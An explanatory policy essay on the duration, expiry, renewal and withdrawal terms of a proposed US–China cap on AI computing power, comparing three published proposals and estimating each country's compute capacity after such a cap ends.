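# Duration, expiry, renewal and withdrawal terms in a US–China cap on AI computing power

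## What a compute cap is and how a treaty can end

A compute cap is an agreed limit on the computing power ("compute") that countries may use or hold for advanced AI. Compute comes from specialised chips that companies install in large data centers, and developers need it to train and run AI models. The United States and China have no such cap. Researchers have proposed caps to reduce the risks from future AI systems, which they say include engineered pandemics, mass unemployment and human extinction.

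Under most of these proposals, the limit would eventually end, because a permanent one would also forgo many of AI's potential benefits. Yet Finke (2026) observes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that how such an agreement would weaken or end has received little attention. This depends on the treaty's time terms, which set how long it lasts, what happens when it expires, what renewal depends on, how a party may leave, and what restrains either side afterwards.

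### Two kinds of cap

Negotiators can put a number on compute, which they cannot easily do for the ideas and data that also improve models. The compute in a training run is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each chip, the share of the time it is busy, and the length of the run. For example, 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second and are busy 40 percent of the time perform about 3.5 × 10^26 operations in 100 days. Outsiders can also look for the chips and the places that make or hold them. Few factories can make the most advanced chips, and a site that holds 100,000 of them draws well over a hundred megawatts, though small sites are harder to find.

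A cap can limit the compute used in a single training run. Finke assumes a cap of this kind and expects models to keep improving under it through better data and better algorithms. In principle, the parties can relax the cap simply by raising the number, and raising it high enough amounts to ending the treaty. But a per-run cap does not stop a country from buying chips. The country may want them to serve customers or to do many smaller training runs, and on the day the limit ends it can use them together for one very large run without any new construction. Some of those chips may have stood idle under the cap. Compute that accumulates unused under a limit and could be used as soon as the limit ends is called compute overhang. At expiry, a per-run cap therefore favors the country with more installed compute (the AI chips it already has running), which today is the United States.

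The other kind of cap limits a country's total installed compute. Neither side can build up a large running stock during the term, so production capacity, the rate at which a country can add compute, matters most at expiry. Chip factories, imports, electricity and construction all limit that rate. Unless the treaty also restricts these, a country could spend the whole term building power stations and chip plants without violating the cap.

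A national total also needs a rule for which country each chip counts toward. Chinese companies rent computing power in data centers outside China, and in November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to restrict the advanced chips in those centers, according to a Reuters report on AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If rented chips count toward the host country, a party can expand abroad while staying under the cap at home. This is less of a problem for a per-run cap, which can apply to whoever does the training.

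### Why time terms are not neutral

The same cap can favor different countries at different dates. In a hypothetical example, Country A has 100 units of installed compute and adds 20 a year, while Country B has 40 and adds 40 a year. Without a cap, B catches up after three years. Now suppose they sign a five-year treaty capping each country's total at its present level.

| Situation | Country A | Country B |
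|---|---|---|
| At signing | 100 | 40 |
| Five years later, without a cap | 200 | 240 |
| Five years later, with the cap | 100 | 40 |
| One year after expiry, if B can now add 100 a year | 120 | 140 |
| One year after expiry, if both can now add 100 a year | 200 | 140 |

The cap favors A while it binds, because A would otherwise have lost its lead in the third year. But if B uses the five years to expand its factories and power supply, it overtakes A nine months after expiry. B's catch-up time, the time it would need to reach A's level if A stood still, falls from eighteen months to about seven. In the last row, A makes the same investment during the cap and keeps its lead despite the surge.

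The level of the cap also matters. If both sides had a ceiling of 100, B could reach parity during the term, and the faster builder would move ahead as soon as the term ended. A Chinese negotiator in B's position would prefer this to a freeze, and would object that a freeze legally requires China to stay behind.

Americans who worry about expiry usually cast the United States as A, the side that is ahead, and China as B, the side that can build faster. The first part is fair, since Finke puts American models about seven months ahead, but the second is less certain. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chip industry, according to AsiaOne. He had reason to say so, because he was defending American chip restrictions at the time. If he is right, the United States could be the faster builder too, at least in chips,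 and Beijing would have more to fear from the cap's expiry than Washington would.

### The ways a treaty stops binding

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which a UN conference adopted in 1969, sets out international law's default rules for ending treaties. These rules matter where the parties have not written their own. Under Article 42, a treaty can end, or a party can leave it, only through the treaty's own clauses or the convention's rules, so a government that simply announces it is no longer bound has broken the treaty.

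**Expiry.** Article 54 allows a treaty to end in whatever way its text provides. A sunset clause ends a treaty on a set date unless the parties act. A cap with such a clause might lapse on December 31, 2031, for example, without either side having to give notice or a reason. The parties can also extend a treaty, continuing it for a further period under its own rules. The United States and China already handle their trade truce in much the same way. They extended it by two months in September 2026 (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026), and it now runs until January 10, 2027 (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

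**Termination by consent.** Article 54 also lets all the parties together end a treaty at any time. For example, the two governments might conclude in 2029 that chip counts no longer indicate what AI systems can do, and drop the cap two years early. Both must agree, so the country that gains from the cap can block this.

**Withdrawal** is one party's lawful exit before the treaty ends. Many treaties contain a clause for it. If a treaty mentions neither termination nor withdrawal, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties bars a party from leaving unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. Even then, the party must give at least twelve months' notice. If a cap had no end date or exit clause and China wanted to leave in the third year, China would have to show, perhaps from the negotiating record, that both sides had understood exit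 to be possible, and then wait out the notice period. Omitting an exit clause therefore favors whichever country benefits from the cap. Under Article 44, a party must withdraw from the whole treaty or not at all, unless the text provides otherwise, so China could not drop the ceiling and still receive American chip declarations.

**Suspension.** A country that suspends a treaty stops performing its obligations without formally leaving. The parties can agree to this, or one of them can do it in response to a serious violation. Under Article 60, a "material breach" of a two-party treaty entitles the other side to end the treaty or suspend all or part of it. A breach is material if a party repudiates the treaty without legal ground or violates a provision essential to its purpose. A quarterly report that arrived a week late would be very unlikely to count. But if inspectors found an undeclared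 American data center with 200,000 chips above the ceiling, China could suspend the ceiling for itself and leave the inspections in place.

The breach rule in Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties creates several problems for drafters. Under Article 45, a country that learns of a violation and carries on as before may lose the right to invoke it, so a government that stays silent to protect its intelligence sources puts that right at risk. Article 65 requires written notice with reasons, then normally at least three months for objections, and if the other side objects, the two must seek a peaceful settlement. A violator could keep installing chips throughout that period. There is an exception for "special urgency", but the term is undefined. While a suspension lasts, Article 72 forbids acts that tend to obstruct the treaty's resumption. It is unclear whether doubling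 one's chip stock would count, because chips can be switched off again, though they rarely are. Drafters can avoid many of these problems by including their own provisions on breach, which take precedence over Article 60.

The rule also depends on the number of parties. Finke assumes a wider treaty among China and the NATO members. Under that treaty, the other parties could end the whole agreement over one country's breach only if they all agreed. A country specially affected by the breach could only suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. However, any innocent party could suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changed every party's position, as a breach of a compute cap might well do.

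**Changed circumstances.** Article 62 lets a party end or leave a treaty after a fundamental change, but only under strict conditions. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations that remain. A party cannot rely on a change caused by its own breach. Finke's example is a country outside the treaty that gains a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members have. That would be a good political reason to leave, but it looks like a weak legal one. Negotiators discuss this scenario in advance, so it is hard to call it unforeseen. The members' obligation would also remain the same, since they would still have to stay under the same cap, though doing so would put them at a greater disadvantage. A country that wants to be able to leave in that case should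 ask for an express clause.

**Replacement.** Under Article 59 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a later treaty between the same parties ends an earlier one if they intended the later treaty to govern the subject, or if the two cannot be applied together. For example, a cap on each country's total computing power in 2031 could replace a cap on individual training runs that began in 2028. The negotiators should state whether the new treaty replaces the earlier one, because the earlier one might otherwise remain in force wherever the two are compatible.

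Article 70 releases the parties from performing a treaty once it has ended, unless they have agreed otherwise. This is the most important default for a compute cap because, as soon as the cap expires, either country may install as many chips as it can get and inspectors lose their right of entry. Any restraint meant to outlast the cap therefore has to be written into the treaty.

### Whether these rules bind the two countries

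China is a party to the convention, but the United States is not. The Wikipedia article *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* lists China's accession and 118 parties as of September 2025. The United States signed on April 24, 1970, according to the U.S. Senate's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1971), in which President Nixon asked for consent to ratify. The Senate never consented. Even so, according to guidance from NOAA, the US oceans and weather agency, the US government generally accepts the convention as an authoritative restatement of customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states through long practice.

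In a dispute over a cap, both governments would therefore probably argue from the same articles. They could still disagree about whether a detail such as the twelve months' notice in Article 56 is customary law or only a term of a convention that the United States never ratified. They can avoid that disagreement by writing the notice periods into the cap.

Finke assumes that neither power could enforce the cap by switching off the other's data centers, and that each would comply mainly to protect its reputation. If so, the legal form of an exit still matters, because a government that leaves under a clause both sides wrote should suffer less damage to its reputation than one that other states regard as a cheat.

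### Where US–China diplomacy stands

No agreement between the United States and China so far limits compute. The current talks grew out of the May 2026 summit in Beijing, after which China's Foreign Ministry confirmed plans for an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, the two sides established that dialogue, with the next round due in November, and agreed on a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House did not define an incident. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, warned at the time that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", which suggests that a treaty with inspectors would be hard to reach.

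Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). He also warned there that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, 2026, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*). Bessent added that the leaders wanted humans involved in any major military action. Neither government has explained how that would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). No limit on compute had followed by early December, and the leaders expect to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

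American specialists disagree about whether the talks should aim at limits. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that place some constraints on China's AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) quote him and disagree in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. They want experts to exchange technical practices without bargaining or a binding treaty, at least until the two sides have rebuilt some trust. They also expect Beijing to treat any pressure on its open-source models as a backdoor attempt to hold back its industry.

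A compute cap would give more reason for the same suspicion, because the United States already restricts the chips China can buy. McGuire and his critics agree that those export controls should stay out of the safety talks, but a cap on national totals would make that hard. China could have a treaty right to a certain number of chips while American law kept it from buying them, and the cap's term would still be running.

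## What three published proposals say about ending a cap

Neither government has published terms for a compute cap, so the most specific ones come from researchers. A team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival, has drafted a full treaty with no end date. Finke recommends a cap that lasts five years. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants a deal that starts in 2029 and lets development restart in 2040. The terms differ mostly because the researchers disagree about how long a treaty between rivals can hold and how long safety research will take.

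### A halt with no end date

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty to stop anyone from building AI that is substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. The site with 100,000 chips in the earlier example would reach that limit in about seven hours, and several existing models were trained with more. Companies could keep running those models, but any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility.

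The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods, because they let developers do more with the same compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer could achieve in five years with about 4 × 10^21 operations what takes 10^24 today. A fixed cap would therefore weaken every year, which is a serious flaw in a treaty meant to last for decades.

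Article XV of the draft gives the treaty unlimited duration. The authors chose this because nobody knows how hard it is to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend (the alignment problem). They accept that a pause of about five years might substantially reduce the risk, but it might also end before researchers had solved the problem. An open-ended treaty allows a long halt even if leaders later decide that a shorter one is enough.

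The proposal intends the halt to end eventually. It suggests that leaders might lift the restrictions once researchers had spent years successfully solving alignment problems and experts agreed that the methods would work on superintelligence. The suggested conditions also include strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored project to continue development. Leaders could add their own conditions, for example on unemployment.

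The duration article contains none of these conditions. To end the halt, the treaty's Executive Council would have to amend the text by consensus, and the Council begins with two members, the United States and China. If American experts judged in 2035 that alignment was solved and China disagreed, the halt would continue. The Council would hold a review conference every three years, but the treaty would stay in force whatever the outcome.

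This default favors whichever country gains from the halt. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty gives up the American lead in AI. The United States would keep its current lead for a while, because existing American models would stay in use, but it could not pull further ahead, so China would no longer have to worry about falling further behind. But a Chinese government that expected to overtake the United States would give up that chance for as long as Washington wanted the halt to continue.

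A party may withdraw from the treaty if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardized its supreme interests. This wording, common in arms control, leaves the judgment to the departing government. The party must give twelve months' notice, compared with 90 days in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The departing country's obligations during those months are much less common. If China gave notice on January 1, 2030, it would have to spend the year helping the other parties certify that it could not develop or run dangerous AI after leaving. It would also have to transfer every large chip cluster and its advanced chipmaking equipment to Council-approved control outside its territory, or permanently disable them. China would leave the treaty on January 1, 2031, with almost no large-scale AI hardware. The authors acknowledge that they did not readily find anything so demanding in past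 withdrawal clauses.

A country that left the treaty would still be subject to what the draft calls "protective actions". If there were credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence, other countries could sabotage its projects by cyberattack, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb its data centers. Parties to the treaty promise not to retaliate against such actions, but a country that had left would no longer be bound by that promise.

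Scher and colleagues want these barriers because one country's departure could set off a race. They also hope the barriers will make an attack on the departing country less likely, since others have less reason to strike a country that has verifiably given up its chips. They mention stronger options too, such as having the two governments install switches in each other's chip clusters that would let either side shut the clusters down permanently.

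Either power seems unlikely to comply, because a government that leaves in the belief that its supreme interests are at stake will not want to dismantle its AI industry. If it refused, the remaining parties would have to tolerate the breach or threaten a nuclear power. The proposal itself notes that sanctions did not stop North Korea's weapons program after it left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. If they did comply, the United States would lose more installed compute, while China would lose the domestic chip industry it is building to escape American export controls.

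One author has since said in an online discussion that the team has no particular expertise in this area, and expressed little confidence in the specific withdrawal terms. The same author expected leaving to be unattractive anyway, because members would have access to chips for running existing models, while outsiders would either get no chips or risk having their AI projects disrupted. This incentive depends on leaders already fearing superintelligence enough to deny chips to outsiders. Another participant asked how a president with that fear would persuade political and business allies to give up so much power permanently.

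### Five years, with the conditions to follow

Finke also thinks nobody can yet specify when it would be safe to resume development, but he sets a deadline for the parties to try. His proposed agreement ends after five years. In that time, the parties create an organization that proposes relaxation conditions, the agreed tests that developers or governments must pass before the cap rises or ends. The tests must cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. Finke compares several kinds of test without recommending one.

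Finke models his proposal on the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer (unrelated to the Vienna convention on treaty law), whose members committed to research before they agreed on binding limits. He reverses that order because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thins. His cap would apply from the first day, and the parties would work out later how to relax it. By then they would also have evidence of how safety research fares under a cap.

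The organization proposes the conditions, but the parties must approve them. Finke expects some governments to worry about AI more than others, and he fears that an organization acting alone might choose tests that are too strict or too lax.

Suppose his cap took effect on January 1, 2028. If the parties accepted a set of conditions by the end of 2032, the agreement would move into a second phase in which the limit rose as developers met those conditions. If they could not agree on conditions, they "may agree to extend the agreement by another 2 years, or terminate it". An extension would keep the cap in place until the end of 2034.

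Finke does not say what happens if the parties disagree, for example if the United States wants the two extra years and China wants to terminate. His text could be read to mean that the cap lapses, because the agreement "should end after 5 years" and nobody has extended it. But he also lists termination as something the parties may choose, which suggests that the cap continues until they do. Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties does not help much, because it defers to the treaty's text, which is unclear on this point.

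The two readings favor different countries. If the cap lapses without agreement, the country that expects to build fastest afterwards can end it by rejecting every proposal, and can plan to do so from the start. Finke warns that developers who expect no renewal could spend the last part of the term preparing for a rapid expansion, and that the parties might have to broaden the restrictions to cover those preparations. If the cap continues without agreement, the country that benefits from it can keep it in place by rejecting every proposal. The same question would return after the two-year extension, since the recommendation does not say what happens if the parties fail to agree a second time.

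The number of parties makes deadlock more likely. With all 32 NATO members and China in the agreement, any one of 33 governments could reject the conditions. Finke suggests that the treaty could instead name a smaller group whose agreement is enough. Limiting that group to the United States and China would remove 31 possible vetoes but keep the US and Chinese ones, which matter most here.

Under Finke's proposal, a party could withdraw after extraordinary events by giving four months' notice. He bases that period on how quickly companies can build a large data center. He includes the right to withdraw mainly because a country outside the agreement might catch up, and he would leave it out if not for that risk.

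Under Finke's recommendation, a country that has left has no further duties, so it would not have to give up its chips or keep admitting inspectors. Finke also sets aside the question of how the other countries should treat a withdrawal they consider invalid. A departing government would find these terms much easier to accept than those of Scher and colleagues, but the remaining countries would have only four months to respond before the departing country could train without limit.

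### A deal meant to finish its work by 2040

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) presents its proposal, Plan A, as a year-by-year story. The group recommends the plan to governments but does not predict that they will follow it. When the group released the proposal in July 2026, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that it was calling for a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China.

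*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, recounts a story in which AI dominates the 2028 presidential election and the US and China reach a deal in 2029. The two countries temporarily stop training new models and move almost all AI chips to sites that the other side can audit. In the early 2030s, training resumes under a ceiling on AI capabilities, which both countries raise at the same rate. They stop raising it in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and use those systems for safety research during a five-year pause. Development toward superintelligence, which would have arrived in 2030 without the deal, restarts in 2040.

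The number of chips keeps growing under Plan A, so it is not strictly a compute cap. A commenter in the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement preferred a variant closer to a cap, which would heavily restrict the supply of chips but let algorithms keep improving. The commenter thought this could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios.

The year 2040 is also an estimate rather than a legal expiry date. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, a writer who contributed to the plan, explains that once governments were very certain their AI systems were aligned, they would give those systems the final say over such things as nuclear weapons, to keep humans from starting a catastrophe. The project guesses that this could happen around 2040. After that, Alexander would accept waiting until 2100 for superintelligence if the aligned systems advised it.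 A treaty based on this plan would therefore need a condition for relaxing the limits, since a sunset clause set for 2040 would lift them whether or not the safety research had succeeded.

The project still aims to finish within a decade or two, mainly because it expects the deal to break down eventually. Alexander cites the nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow, which lasted for a few decades before the last of them expired in 2026. Hidden chips are another reason to hurry. He reports an estimate that the two governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the remaining 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to become decisive. Training also requires less computing power over time, so a university's computers might one day be enough to produce dangerous AI, and inspectors could not monitor every university.

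Scher and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the falling cost of training. They would restrict the research that makes training cheaper, so that the halt can continue. The AI Futures Project would also try to slow that research, but it doubts that a complete halt would last. It thinks even a well-run halt could plausibly collapse within about a decade and lead to another race.

Plan A has a roughly 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years, according to the project's own analysis as reported in Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* (2026). A deal signed in 2029 would have only about an even chance of still working properly in 2039, a year before the planned restart. Individual authors put the odds of anything like Plan A happening at 3 to 15 percent.

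Another commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement suggested that governments could make collapse less dangerous by destroying the factories and machines that make advanced chips. By the commenter's estimate, a new race would then need 10 to 20 years to get going, and diplomats could use that time to revive the deal. One of the plan's authors replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried mainly that a hidden stock of 100,000 chips would matter far more if nobody else had any.

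Friedman thinks the plan avoids the hardest bargain, which is over relative power. It would give China access to American algorithms and time for its companies to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to make. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a clear American lead as containment. He also doubts the project's expectation that Chinese leaders would sign once they understood the dangers. They might understand the dangers and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to stronger AI that exposed their research to foreigners.

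### Who decides when the governments disagree

Both the pause and the restart in Plan A require the two governments to agree on what is safe. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for settling such questions. The plan has a lot of detail on how each government could see what the other was doing, and on how each could destroy the other's data centers if the deal broke down, but almost no detail on what they would do before that point.

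In the essay's example, which comes from the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 toward AI that learns on the job. Chinese regulators consider the work safe, but American regulators want to ban it because changes to a model after release could invalidate the tests it passed beforehand. The dispute reaches the US president, who calls Xi. The two leaders bargain, make threats and yell at each other until Xi accepts a ban that applies to both countries. In the scenario, countries generally ban whatever a majority of them considers unsafe, with each country's view weighted by its bargaining power.

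The critic replies that governments sign agreements to narrow this kind of bargaining. The World Trade Organization's dispute system, for example, is supposed to produce different results than raw power would. Neither government is likely to give the other power over its data centers without knowing how they would resolve ordinary disagreements. The critic also suspects that the gap will be hard to fill, because two countries voting alone can deadlock and neither wants to give a third the deciding vote.

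One of the plan's authors answered that the group had debated how much structure to impose and still thought it had chosen well. The author invited the critic to propose something better, and argued that open research and the threat of mutual destruction would improve on the present situation even if governments had to "muddle through" each case. The critic replied that the lack of structure could prevent the deal from being signed. A government could also use the threat for reasons unrelated to AI safety. For instance, Beijing might gain from destroying both countries' AI chips if China's economy came to depend on them less than America's did.

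The critic has the stronger argument, at least on time terms. "Muddling through" leaves open whether the ceiling stays in place while the two sides argue. If it does, the country that prefers a longer pause can prolong it by refusing to agree. If each country may proceed as it chooses, the pause ends as soon as one of them loses patience. A treaty can specify which of these rules applies even if it cannot make the leaders agree. Friedman would add withdrawal periods and third-party dispute resolution, and would start with narrower commitments.

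Scher and colleagues do provide a procedure for handling alleged violations. The accused country must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, after which the Executive Council can take up the case. But inspecting a suspected site requires the Council's consensus. Since the United States and China both sit on the Council, either could block an inspection of its own territory. An accuser with credible evidence could still take protective action, which the Council would review only afterwards. In a serious dispute between the two powers, this procedure could have much the same result as Plan A.

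The table sets out the time terms of the three proposals.

| Proposal | Term | Default at the end | Notice period | What survives exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Unlimited | The halt continues until the Executive Council agrees to lift it | 12 months | Loss of large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment; exposure to protective actions |
| Finke | Five years, with a possible two more | Unclear if the parties agree on nothing | 4 months | No continuing duties |
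| AI Futures Project | Deal in 2029, pause from 2035, restart in 2040 | The restart depends on confidence in alignment; no rule for deadlock | None set | Each side's ability to destroy the other's data centers |

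## Estimating what each side could build after expiry

How much compute a country could have after a cap expires depends on the compute it has installed on the last day, the chips it has in storage, and the compute it can add each month afterward. A surge after expiry, meaning a rapid addition of compute once the cap no longer binds, can draw on stored chips, new production or both. The calculation is simple, but the result depends mostly on monthly additions, which foreign governments find hard to estimate.

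### How to calculate a surge

Suppose that stored chips can start work on the first day and that each country then adds compute at a steady rate. The country behind draws level after this many months:

(leader's installed and stored compute − follower's installed and stored compute) ÷ (follower's monthly additions − leader's monthly additions)

In an invented example, the United States has 80 units of compute at expiry and adds 4 a month, while China has 20 and adds 6. The gap of 60 units shrinks by 2 a month, so China catches up in 30 months. The other rows change one assumption at a time.

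| Invented case | United States | China | Months until China draws level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 80 installed, adds 4 a month | 20 installed, adds 6 a month | 30 |
| China builds faster | 80 installed, adds 4 a month | 20 installed, adds 9 a month | 12 |
| China also has a stockpile | 80 installed, adds 4 a month | 20 installed, 30 stored, adds 9 a month | 6 |
| The United States speeds up too | 80 installed, adds 7 a month | 20 installed, 30 stored, adds 9 a month | 15 |

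An error about monthly additions affects the estimated date far more than an error about installed compute. In the starting case, an intelligence agency that miscounts China's installed chips by 2 units is wrong by one month about when China will catch up. If it misjudges China's monthly additions by 2 units, China could actually take 15 months to catch up, or might never do so.

The formula also assumes that data centers are ready for the stored chips. If China had 30 units in warehouses but needed 24 months to build data centers for them, its regular additions of 9 a month would bring it level after 12 months, and the stockpile would not change the date. Inspectors who find stored chips should also look for empty buildings with a power supply.

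The estimate also simplifies by assuming that both countries add compute at a constant rate. The compute in the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to *AI chips*, a collection of findings from the research group Epoch AI. If both countries' additions grew at that pace in the starting case, China would catch up in about 16 months instead of 30, which also affects how long a cap can safely last.

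### Compute each country has now

Analysts usually count compute in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the processing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Stanford University's AI institute (Stanford HAI, 2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Together, these figures imply roughly 12 million H100-equivalents in the United States and a little under 2 million in China.

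The Chinese figure is the less certain of the two. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own data on Chinese systems as a lower bound because China discloses little about its computing infrastructure. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of the country's compute. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, say that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts are now in China. A cap on national totals would need a declared baseline, and an accurate Chinese declaration would have to include chips smuggled in despite US export controls.

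None of these figures covers the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the US restrictions of November 2026 require a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. The rule also extends license requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American buyers. Any estimate needs a separate line for rented compute because US licensing decisions could shrink or expand it faster than any construction program could.

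### Chips each country can make or buy

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much more powerful, so its output comes to 23 million H100-equivalents and Huawei's to 880,000, less than 4 percent as much. Counting each country's other suppliers would not narrow the gap much. Broadcom, which makes Google's AI chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than twice what Huawei will make all year.

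Even these numbers probably overstate what Huawei's chips can do, because they measure theoretical performance. The Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips but could not complete a training run, even with Huawei's engineers on hand, and went back to using Nvidia's.

China's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. China makes little of it so far. Epoch AI estimates that with only Chinese-made memory, Huawei would produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, when Nvidia might produce nearly 100 million. China also lacks the most advanced machines for printing chips, and Epoch AI does not expect Chinese versions before 2030.

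Huawei has kept making AI chips partly by using foreign parts that Chinese companies stockpiled. Before American controls on high-bandwidth memory took effect in December 2024, these companies had bought more than 10 million stacks of it, enough for one to two million Huawei AI chips. That was more than a year's supply at Huawei's 2025 production rate of 800,000 chips. A treaty that counted only finished chips would not have covered this stockpile, which Epoch AI expects to run out in 2026.

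Imports could add to China's computing power faster than Chinese factories can. If the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in one year, China would gain more compute than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029, according to the American think tank CFR. China's monthly additions after expiry would therefore depend partly on American export policy.

### Electricity, construction and models

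China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, and the United States added about a tenth as much, according to *Build AI in America* (2025), a policy paper by the American AI developer Anthropic. Much of China's new capacity was solar and wind, which on average produce well below their rated capacity, but the difference is still very large.

Chinese AI now needs only a small part of that electricity. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of power for its computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. At that ratio, all the chips Huawei makes in 2026 would need about 2 gigawatts, or half a percent of the capacity China added in 2024. Spare electricity will not speed up a Chinese surge until the country has many more chips.

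In the United States, electricity is the tighter constraint. Anthropic estimated that American AI would need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028, and that a new power plant typically waits four to six years for approval to connect to the grid. Many companies avoid the wait by installing gas turbines beside their data centers. But GE Vernova, one of the largest turbine makers, is sold out through 2028, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026).

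Construction times in the US and China differ less than China's reputation for building quickly suggests. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large American data center takes about 24 months from approval to running chips. OpenAI switched on the first phase of its site in Abilene, Texas, in 13 months, and Quartz (2026) reported a projection that xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis would reach a gigawatt in 12 months. At Horinger, in China, the first building took 20 months, from land clearing in October 2023 to operation in June 2025. Buildings there have taken an average of about two years to go from a bare shell to nearly full operation.

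One site is weak evidence, and a company that is short of chips has little reason to build quickly. Anthropic says Chinese regulators usually issue construction permits in three to six months, while American federal and local reviews can take years. The 24-month American estimate leaves out early land permits and planning, so China may have a larger advantage on projects that start from scratch. DeepSeek's planned one-gigawatt data center in Inner Mongolia may be a better test. It could start partial operations in late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*.

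The gap between the two countries' best models is much smaller than the gap in compute. Finke estimates the model gap at seven months, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that it could grow to nine. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, rate China and the G7-led group of countries as equals in AI models. Chinese developers evidently use their chips efficiently, so China might need less compute than the United States to take the lead in models. A surge estimate based on chip counts alone could therefore make the American position look safer than it is.

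| Measure | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI compute since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | Epoch AI |
| Output of the leading chip designer, 2026 | Nvidia: 23 million H100-equivalents | Huawei: 0.88 million | Epoch AI |
| Generating capacity added, 2024 | About 40 gigawatts | Over 400 gigawatts | Anthropic |
| Time to build a large data center | About 24 months | About 24 months per building at one site | Phillips-Robins and colleagues; Epoch AI |
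| Lag behind the best models | None | Up to nine months | Ahmed |

### Which side expiry would favor

If a cap expired today, the formula would give no date by which China would catch up. Suppose the United States kept receiving 72 percent of Nvidia's output, or about 17 million H100-equivalents a year. To close a gap of about 10 million in two years, China would have to add about 22 million a year, which is 25 times what Huawei will make in 2026. These figures leave out smaller suppliers on both sides, but including them would not change the conclusion.

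Many American analysts stress the US advantage in compute. The Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, expects compute to be the decisive factor in AI competition and sees a substantial lead for the United States and its allies. CFR thinks Huawei has virtually no chance of closing the gap with Nvidia, and Epoch AI does not expect Huawei to close it this decade. American companies also have more money to spend. The largest will put about $670 billion into compute in 2026, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, while China has invested a little over $150 billion in its AI supply chain since 2014, plus a 2024 support package worth up to $47.5 billion.

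The main weakness in US capacity to build after expiry is where the chips are made. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost every leading AI chip, and China claims Taiwan as its territory. A blockade or a war would cut off most of the production capacity the United States relies on, though China would suffer too. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States.

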